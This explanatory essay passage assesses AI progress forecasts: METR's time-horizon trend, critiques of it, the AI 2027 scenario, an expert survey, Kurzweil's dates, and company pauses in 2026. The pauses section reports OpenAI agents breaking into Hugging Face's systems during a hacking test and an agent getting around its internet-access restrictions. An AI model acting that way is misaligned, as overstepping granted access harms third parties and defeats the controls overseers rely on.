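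METR makes a more limited claim. It fits an exponential because that matches the past data better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. It does not use an S-curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and small differences in early data would give very different ceilings. These are good reasons to fit an exponential to the past data, but they do not show how long the trend will continue, and METR does not claim that they do.

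In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasters have extended METR's trend too far. He compared the trend with what OpenAI and Google report about their own research work. He estimated that in November 2026 their AI systems succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. A projection of METR's trend gave figures 33 and 41 times as long. A 33-fold gap matters less if growth continues, because it is only about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the horizon for real work at OpenAI is also growing much more slowly than the forecasts assumed.

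OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 gives enough data for a rough check. Between March and October, the company's agents (AI systems that work on their own) raised their success rate from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. If we count these as tasks of three and six hours and draw METR's curve through the two rates for each month, the 50 percent horizon rises from about 54 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. The second result is much less certain because it relies on extending the curve far below the task lengths that OpenAI reported, though it comes close to Naam's estimate.

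If this is roughly right, both sides have a case. The trend is not much slower than METR's if success half the time is enough, but there is very little growth if agents must succeed four times out of five. On METR's tasks, the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, so the difference appears to come from real work. Results also vary with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve its models. Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where models are easiest to train because developers can check answers automatically.

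Another finding, from November 2026, suggests that the rate has changed again. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research and concluded that more computing power was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate.

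The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from the report puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He added that the estimates could be wrong, a bottleneck could intervene, or the companies could stop or be stopped by governments, all exceptions that a fixed law would not allow. If METR is right about Anthropic, a doubling time from 2024 or 2025 is already out of date, this time because it is too long.

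### Ranges, conditions and second thoughts

The best-known forecast built on time horizons is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The title gives the authors' single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. Instead of assuming one fixed doubling time, they divided the probability among a constant doubling time, a lengthening one and a shrinking one. In the shrinking case, each doubling took about 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit within 45 months, and the calculated horizon becomes infinite. Much of the chance of an early date came from this accelerating case, for which past data gave little direct support.

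The group has since changed its model and its dates more than once. By late 2025 Kokotajlo's estimate was "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". A new model that December put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had, mostly because the group had become less confident that partly automated research would speed up progress. The new model still relied on METR's measure, which the group called "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. These revisions are consistent with treating the rate as an estimate, and they mean that the dates in the original scenario no longer represent its authors' views.

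The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks experts for probabilities and lets them decide how much weight a trend deserves. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's survey from April and May 2026. The median forecast was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. To qualify, an AI had to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel gave dates only on the assumption that this agreement would come before 2100, and the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments).

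Without the condition that it happens this century, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, which is half of 80 percent. Quoting the survey as "experts expect it in 2050" leaves out the one-in-five chance that it does not happen this century. The institute has also reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress, so a cautious method doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. But a range with stated conditions is more useful than a single year, because readers can see what would change the forecast.

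### The pauses of 2026

AI companies deliberately slowed some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the largest planned run of such training stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September an agent at OpenAI got around the restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses in which the models operate tools.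 Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

These decisions contradict the idea that AI improves at a rate independent of human choices. The companies had the chips, money and ideas to continue, but chose not to for a while. OpenAI also moved people to other work. The time its staff recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, rising faster after the July incident.

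A defender of the trend can answer that the pauses were short. If horizons double every four months, a complete halt of two weeks leaves them about 8 percent lower than they would have been, a difference too small for METR to detect. By late November OpenAI had released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Delaying a release also may not delay research, since companies can use unreleased models themselves. And Google announced a new leading model within a week of OpenAI's September pause, as one would expect if competition keeps the trend going.

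So the pauses are good evidence that a company can change the pace, but weak evidence that the industry will. At the same rate, a one-year halt by every leading developer would mean three fewer doublings, leaving horizons at an eighth of their projected length. No model fitted to past horizons can give the probability of such a halt, because the data contain no example of one.

### Kurzweil keeps his dates

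Kurzweil still relies on the law of accelerating returns, and his dates have not changed. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the sequel to his 2005 book, he again predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, when he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence by merging with machines. He repeated both dates in an interview with the *Guardian* in June 2024. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2025, he complained that people still do not appreciate that progress is accelerating.

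Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI looks much less eccentric than it did in 2005, when most researchers would have put it decades later. That is a success for him, whatever happens by 2029, though it came from large budgets and better algorithms as much as from the cheap computing he relied on. His forecast of growth in computing power has been less accurate. He writes in the new book that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the earlier one came out. That is very fast growth, a doubling every 16 months over 18 years, but it is only about a twentieth of the 220,000-fold increase predicted by the formula he published in 2001. He has kept 2045 as the date of the singularity.
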